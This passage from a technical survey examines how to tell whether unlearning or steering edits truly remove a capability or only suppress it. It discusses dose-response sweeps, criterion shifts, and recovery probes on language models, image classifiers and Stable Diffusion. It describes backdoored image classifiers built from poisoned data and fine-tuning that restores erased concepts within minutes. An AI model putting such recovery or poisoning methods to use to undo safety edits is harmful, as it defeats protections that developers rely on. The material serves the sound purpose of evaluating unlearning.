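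The researchers defined a threshold strength at which the model's first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100 for relevance. They tested ten strengths on either side of it. Restarts peaked at 2.7% of responses slightly below the threshold, and restarts that improved the answer peaked at 1.0%. The model had less to correct when steering was weaker, and its text became too repetitive to recover when steering was stronger. These peaks represent roughly six restarts and two improvements out of about 226 responses at each strength, so their exact position is uncertain. In a larger experiment that set the strength separately for each vector, the rates were 7.4% and 3.8%.

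If the model resists steering only at middle doses, the dose-response curve bends. Suppose steering alone would push 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of answers off topic at four evenly spaced doses, and the model repairs a quarter of the off-topic answers at the two middle doses. The experimenter would then measure 20%, 30%, 45% and 80%, a slow rise followed by a jump instead of a straight line, even though the vector acts the same way. The real effect was much smaller, since at most 3.8% of answers recovered. However, instructing the model to stop and get back on track raised successful corrections to 14.8%, which could visibly change a curve.

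Most of these corrections seem to be reactions to the text rather than to the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. They also identified 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Holding these at zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while deleting random features did not lower it. Zeroing features is a deletion within the run, like projection, and an experimenter could use it to check how much of a bend in the dose-response curve comes from self-correction.

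### Moving the criterion

A steering curve can therefore bend for several reasons, none of which involves removal. To find out whether steering has moved a threshold or reduced sensitivity, an experimenter needs d′ and a second measure from the same hit rate H and false-alarm rate F. This is the *criterion*, c, which shows how reluctant the model is to respond:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between the average evidence with the target and the average without it. A positive c means that the model responds reluctantly. The smoke alarm gives these values:

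| Alarm | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Turned down | 16% | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |
| Dead sensor | 16% | 16% | 0 | 1 |

Both faults raise the criterion c, because losing the sensor moves the midpoint even if the threshold stays the same. A higher c therefore suggests a threshold shift only if d′ hasn't changed.

Dong and colleagues tested sixteen language models to see whether steering moves c in this way. They asked each model whether using a tool would be wise in a physical situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room, and trained a probe to predict the model's own "Yes" or "No" from its activations. They used the probe's direction as the steering vector and measured its effect on a different task of 600 requests, half of which called for a tool.

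The criterion shifted significantly toward acting in eleven of the sixteen models. Four of these also passed every further check: the effect changed steadily with steering strength, was at least three times as large as with control vectors of the same size, and stayed at least half as large after the researchers projected out directions for refusal, flattery and general engagement. The other seven failed at least one check; in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, a control vector moved the criterion as much as the intended one. Another four showed no significant shift. In the last, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, no tested strength kept d′ stable.

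Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, and found that c often changed at those strengths. Because they selected for stable d′, these results do not show that steering usually preserves sensitivity. On two of four further benchmarks, no strength of the same vector kept d′ stable for Mistral-24B.

A cleaner test used two models and the physical questions themselves. The researchers fitted the direction on half of the questions, chose the strength that gave the best accuracy on that half, and measured the effect on the other half. In Qwen3.5-9B, c fell from 0.75 to 0.42 while d′ changed by only 0.02. In Qwen3.5-27B, c fell from 0.57 to 0.39 while d′ changed by 0.03. The researchers didn't use d′ to choose the strength, so its stability here is evidence that the threshold shifted.

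Even d′ can change when only the threshold moves, because the formula assumes that the evidence varies equally with and without the target. Let the evidence without the target have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the evidence with it have an average of μ and a standard deviation of 1/s. For a threshold t,

d′ = sμ − (s − 1)t and c = ½[(s + 1)t − sμ]

If s is not 1, moving t changes both d′ and c. Dong and colleagues found such a case after training a copy of Qwen3-8B to imitate its steered self. On one benchmark, s was 1.42 and c fell by 1.99. Moving the threshold alone would have raised d′ by about 0.69, and it rose by 0.72. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell by 0.012. AUROC is therefore the safer check on sensitivity when experimenters can read the model's answer probabilities.

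A criterion can also reflect a bias toward a word rather than toward a decision. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant using it. Four of the sixteen models tested this way still mostly answered "No", so their apparent reluctance to use tools was largely a preference for that word. An unlearning test could have the same problem if an edit made a model favour one option letter in multiple-choice questions.

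### How far to turn the dose

A sweep needs a maximum dose, but models collapse at different steering strengths. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered seven models along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant states while the models wrote about one of two places with meaningless names. They then asked each model which place it would continue in. They used two checks to set the maximum steering strength.

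The first check was for coherence. A simple program marked a passage as broken if it had fewer than four words, repeated more than half of its three-word sequences, or used fewer than five different words in every twenty. At least 75% of passages had to pass. The second check was whether the text contained the intended content. Berg and Kaiser fed the steered passages back through the model with steering off and measured its activations along the pleasant–unpleasant direction. The average had to differ from that of unsteered passages in the intended way, with a t-statistic of at least two in size.

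Berg and Kaiser set each model's top dose at the strongest one that passed both checks for pleasant and unpleasant steering alike. If either kind of steering never passed the arrival check, they used the strongest coherent dose instead. The top dose ranged from 15% of the typical activation size in Gemma-3-27B to 70% in Mistral-24B. They defined this top dose as 1 for each model, which puts the models on a common scale, though only relative to these two checks. They also steered with random vectors of the same size, to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of adding any vector of that size.

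The arrival check is a useful addition to the dose-response test, because a flat curve means little if the vector never changed the content. The coherence check is fairly lenient. It allows a quarter of the passages to be broken, and fluent text can hide other damage. Berg and Kaiser found that Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-24B became much less accurate at repeating an earlier passage word for word as the dose rose, even within the permitted range.

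Their main experiment reveals another problem for sweeps. Language models store intermediate results for the text they have already processed, and these results keep traces of earlier steering. In one OLMo-2-32B conversation, the model preferred the steered place by 3.53 on a log-probability scale. After the researchers reprocessed the same words without steering, the preference was 1.78. Setting α back to zero restores the model but leaves these stored results in place, so each dose in a sweep must start without them.

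### One jump per prompt

The dose at which steering takes effect also varies from prompt to prompt. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) compared steering vectors built from different sets of harmful and harmless requests. They steered Tülu-3-8B towards refusal and recorded the lowest dose at which it refused each harmless request it would otherwise have answered. The table shows the results for one vector on two sets of 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

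| | No steering | Dose 2 | Dose 4 | Dose 6 | Dose 8 | Median dose of first refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, refused | 16% | 55% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 3 |
| XSTest, broken text | – | 0% | 0% | 23% | 76% | – |
| OR-Bench, refused | 46% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| OR-Bench, broken text | – | 0% | 0% | 1% | 84% | – |

The refusal rate on XSTest climbs over several doses, but no single request is 55% refused. The model always chose its most likely next word, so each request had one answer at each dose, which either was a refusal or was not. If a request stays refused once it has flipped, the average curve is

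R(α) = share of requests whose flipping dose is at most α

The slope of the curve then shows how many requests flip at each dose, not how gradually any one request changes. On XSTest, 39 requests flipped by dose 2 and another 42 between doses 2 and 4. If all 84 requests that the unsteered model answered had flipped at the same dose, the curve would have had a cliff, even with each request changing in the same way.

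The median flipping dose on Alpaca, a set of ordinary requests that do not resemble harmful ones, was 5. A test set that mixed all three kinds of request would give a curve that rises more smoothly and over a wider range of doses than the curve for any one kind.

Bodin and colleagues also measured broken text at every dose, which the refusal curve doesn't show. At dose 8, 99% of the XSTest answers still counted as refusals, although 76% repeated themselves. The researchers scaled all their vectors to the same length before comparing them, since a longer vector would otherwise seem to need a smaller coefficient just because of its length.

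As with blended weights, the answer to a request may change abruptly even though the log-odds of refusing moved steadily. An experimenter can check for this by plotting the log-odds for each request separately, and marking broken answers, before averaging.

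## Turning up the recovery instead of the edit

Nadaf's version of the dose-response test keeps the edit fixed and varies the effort spent on undoing it. The dose may be the number of training steps, the number of examples or the strength of a steering vector, and the response is the amount of missing output that returns. If a small dose restores most of the output, the model probably still had the information, because a dose that small could hardly have taught it again. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) applies this reasoning to score unlearning methods by how quickly a model relearns the forgotten data.

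*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tests the reasoning on networks whose learned rules, called clauses, have a structure that can be compared before and after an edit. The researchers erased one clause by three methods and measured how far its structure had moved by cosine distance, where 0 means the structure is unchanged and 1 means the new structure is unrelated to the old one. They then retrained each network for up to 60 passes through the data and counted the passes it needed to detect 80% of the clause's positive cases.

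| Erasure method | Change in the clause's structure | Passes needed, training on the clause | Runs that failed, training on the clause | Runs that failed, training on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 0% | 54% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 0% | 17% |
| PPD | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | 0% | 100% |

The paper's caption calls the percentages success rates, but the rows with 100% give no recovery time, so they must be failure rates.

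As expected, networks that had kept the clause's structure relearned it faster than those that had lost it. But every network had relearned the clause after 30 passes of training, so the final results alone showed no difference between the methods. Training on other clauses gave a clearer contrast, because that data could not teach the network the missing clause. It restored the clause in nearly half of the runs after gradient ascent, but in none after PPD.

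### Restoring a class inside an image classifier

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class without retraining. They took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on two ten-class image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They then used twelve methods to make it forget birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette.

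They used sparse autoencoders to find where the classifier represents a class. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Many of these features respond to something recognizable, so a researcher can change one and convert the list back into activations.

Jang and colleagues examined layers 8, 9 and 10. They discarded features that were always or never active and ranked the rest by F1 score, which is high when a feature responds to most pictures of the class and to few others. They kept the top 20 features for birds and the top 40 for gas pumps. Deleting these features from the original model lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

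After matching the features of the original and edited models, they changed each selected feature in the edited model to

ĥ = h_unl + α(h_orig − h_unl)

where h_orig and h_unl are the feature's values in the original and the edited model, and α is the steering coefficient. The edited model's remaining layers then classified the picture. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class, using whichever of the three layers restored the most.

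| Method | Birds, after unlearning | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, after unlearning | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| AdvNegGrad | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% |
| L1-Sparse | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Finetune | 46.9% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 84.7% |
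| UNSIR | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 82.3% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0.0% | 38.6% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Eight of the twelve methods exceeded 80% on both datasets, and Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class. They regard EU-K as effective deletion and note that SSD, Bad-T and CF-K also resisted restoration better than the rest.

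### A push ten times the difference

Jang and colleagues used a single steering strength, α = 10, so their results give one point on each recovery curve. At α = 1 the selected features would match their values in the original model, and at α = 10 they go far past those values. If a feature is 3 in the original model and 1 in the edited one, the formula gives 3 at α = 1 and 21 at α = 10.

A push of that size can hide the difference between a model that kept a class and one that never learned it. Suppose a feature for birds is 3 in the original model and 0 in the edited one, so the probe raises it to 3α. The later layers then answer "bird" with probability σ(3kα − 4), where k is how strongly they connect the feature with the answer. A model that kept the connection might have k = 2, and a model that never learned it might have k = 0.2 by accident. At α = 1, the first model would answer "bird"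 88% of the time and the second 3%, but at α = 10 the rates would be almost 100% and 88%. Sweeping α would show the difference, because the first model reaches 50% at α = 0.67 and the second at α = 6.7.

The row for Retrain suggests that something like this happened. Those models started from the pretrained network and trained only on the other nine classes, yet the probe restored birds to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that survive from pretraining. ImageNet-21K includes birds, so the network may well have had features for them. But if retraining began with a new output layer, the "bird" output was never trained on birds, and pretraining cannot explain why it scored highest.

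When their restored accuracy is compared with Retrain's, the other methods look much less like suppression. At layer 8, the highest restored accuracy for birds was 100%, only 4.3 points above Retrain's. For gas pumps at the same layer, Retrain reached 43.4%, and only L1-Sparse exceeded it.

For each picture, the probe also copies feature values from the original model into the edited one. It therefore tests whether the edited model's later layers can still use the features, not whether its earlier layers still produce them. Testing pictures without the target exposed the absolute-value change in the small network, but it would not reveal this problem. The original model's bird features are mostly inactive for a picture of a truck, so the probe would have little to copy. A stricter version would multiply the edited model's own features instead, since a feature that has fallen to zero stays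 at zero however large the multiplier.

### Retraining erased image generators

Liu and Zhang used brief fine-tuning to bring back concepts that ESD and UCE had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested ten kinds of object and five artists' styles with two forms of training.

*DreamBooth* is a standard technique for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. It ties the pictures to a rare word, and a second loss term on pictures of the general category limits overfitting. Liu and Zhang ran it for 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Their other probe, *ESD-Attack*, reverses the training objective of ESD and ran for about 200 steps at 10⁻⁵. It trains the edited model to predict

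ε(x, c*) + γ[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where c names the erased concept, c* names something broader, such as "a photo of a building" for a church, and γ sets how strongly the training pushes towards the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the object, averaged over the ten objects.

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
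| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

On one consumer graphics card, recovering the cassette player took only about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with ESD-Attack. Liu and Zhang conclude that both erasure methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. Which method looks easier to reverse depends on the probe. Accuracy was about 28 points higher for ESD than for UCE after ESD-Attack, but about 11 points lower after DreamBooth.

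They also state a formal criterion, under which an edit did not really remove a concept if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives that concept a probability above zero. The criterion doesn't specify how small the change must be or how far above zero the probability must rise. As with Lu and colleagues' proof sketch for added noise, the probability may be too small to matter, and a model that never learned the concept could also meet the condition.

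In both probes, the training itself may supply the concept. The formula for ESD-Attack uses the symbol that Liu and Zhang use elsewhere for the original weights, and the results suggest that the training target came from the original model. After a complete ESD edit, the bracket would equal −ηg, where g is what the name added before the edit and η is the strength of the erasure. A target built from the edited model would therefore push the pictures further from the concept, but the objects returned to their original level. If the target came from the original model, ESD-Attack measures how fast the edited model can be trained to copy the original.

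DreamBooth trains the model on pictures of the concept, and it is normally used to teach a generator things it does not know. Some scores after DreamBooth were well above the original model's. For pictures in the style of Caravaggio, CLIP similarity to the style's name was 0.226 in the original model, 0.099 after ESD, and 0.971 after DreamBooth. Recognition of chain saws was 77.25% in the original model, 0% after UCE, and 98.5% after DreamBooth. At least part of those gains must come from new learning or from a change in how the model draws the concept. DreamBooth could also make recognition worse. Golf balls were still recognizable in 68.5% of pictures after UCE, but in only 15% after the attempted recovery.

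The results for cassette players suggest that 500 steps of DreamBooth may not be enough to teach a model every object from nothing. The classifier recognized cassette players in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures, and in 5% to 9% after erasure and DreamBooth. If 500 steps were enough, the figure after DreamBooth should have been much higher. However, the classifier may just be bad at recognizing cassette players.

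### The same effort on a model that never learned the target

An experimenter can measure how much of the recovery comes from the probe itself by running the same sweep on a model that never learned the target. This extends Yoon and colleagues' comparison with a retrained reference to the whole curve. If both models recover equally fast, the recovery is not evidence that the edited model kept anything.

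Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, ran this control on image classifiers with a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the classifier give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a certain mark. An attacker creates the rule by adding poisoned pictures to the training data. The researchers edited the last layer of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using the only tenth of the poisoned pictures they knew about. The attack then succeeded 1.5% to 7.8% of the time. One training step on 120 clean pictures and 8 poisoned ones brought the backdoor back, while the same step left the attack's success rate near zero in a classifier that had never had the backdoor.

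That comparison is good evidence of suppression, because eight poisoned pictures were too few to teach a clean model the rule. The control for this test has to be a model without the backdoor. Retraining without the known poisoned pictures would not have produced one, because the other 90% of the poisoned pictures stayed in the training data. The attack still succeeded 76% to 100% of the time after such retraining.

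Siddiqui and colleagues had an even cleaner design, since their probe supplied none of the forgotten pictures and their retrained network gained nothing from it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets the same standard for language models: fine-tuning on harmless data should not make a retrained model recover the target. Jang and colleagues' control, Retrain, was only partial because it had still been trained on ImageNet-21K, and Liu and Zhang had no control. The noise and inpainting probes of Lu and colleagues also need one.

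A model that was never trained on the forgotten class can also score well above zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a probe may still find the class because it resembles classes the model was trained on. They therefore recommend training several such models as references, with different random seeds, and comparing the edited model with that group at every layer. A score far above the group suggests that the edit hid the data, and a score far below it suggests that the edit erased more than retraining would have.

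Comparing how much effort two models need to reach the same recovery is usually more informative than comparing their recoveries at one level of effort. In the invented example with birds, the model without the connection needs ten times the steering strength to reach any given response. This ratio is like a pharmacologist's dose ratio, and using it avoids the ceiling that both models approach at high doses. Changing the unit of effort can change the size of the ratio, but not which model needs more effort.

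For a large image generator, the control takes a lot of compute because it requires training the whole model again without churches or golf balls. A substitute that needs less compute is to run DreamBooth on the unedited generator, with the same number of pictures and steps, using an object that was certainly not in its training data, such as a newly designed product. The object should be about as hard to draw as the erased one. That is difficult to guarantee, but testing several such objects would at least give a range of speeds for learning something new.

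### When nothing comes back

A failed recovery shows only that one probe, at the strengths tried, did not restore the output. EU-K, which Jang and colleagues regard as deletion, may be an example. The method resets a network's last K layers and retrains them on the retain set, while the earlier layers stay frozen. The edited model's activations at a frozen layer match the original's, so h_orig − h_unl should be zero and the formula adds nothing at any α. The restored accuracy of 0% would then come from a probe that added nothing, applied to layers that still held all their original information. Bad-T shows another weakness of the probe, since the attempted restoration lowered accuracy on birds from 9.5% to less than 1%. Converting activations into features and back loses some detail, so a sweep should include α = 0 to measure that loss.

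The result also depends on the layer where the experimenter restores the features. After the model was trained with random labels, restoring the features for gas pumps at layer 8 raised accuracy to only 4.3%, but restoring them at layer 9 raised it to 82.8%, and at layer 10 to 99.8%.

Training probes can fail by pushing the weights in an unhelpful direction. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) analyses a simplified diffusion model and finds that whether an erased concept returns depends partly on how much the new training's gradients overlap with the directions the edit suppressed. Without that overlap, training may leave the concept hidden. PPD gave a puzzling result of this kind in the networks with readable clauses. Training on the missing clause alone restored it in every run, but training on all the clauses together never did within 60 passes.

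Tests that look only at outputs cannot detect some hidden information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for any model, one can build another that gives identical outputs on every input but whose hidden layer also contains all the features of the model before unlearning. These features connect to the output with weights of zero, so no prompt, however strong, would reveal them. A linear probe on the hidden layer would still recover whatever it could recover from the original model. However, Samanta and colleagues warn that a linear probe's failure to recover information does not prove that the information is absent.

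If a probe fails to recover a class, an experimenter can judge whether the failure is evidence of removal by trying the same probe on an edit that certainly suppresses. For example, deleting a class's output unit stops the classifier from predicting the class but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. A probe that cannot recover the class after that edit is too weak to test a deeper one. If a few training steps restore the deleted output but recover nothing after the edit under test, the failure is some evidence of removal, provided that the model can still learn other classes at the normal speed.
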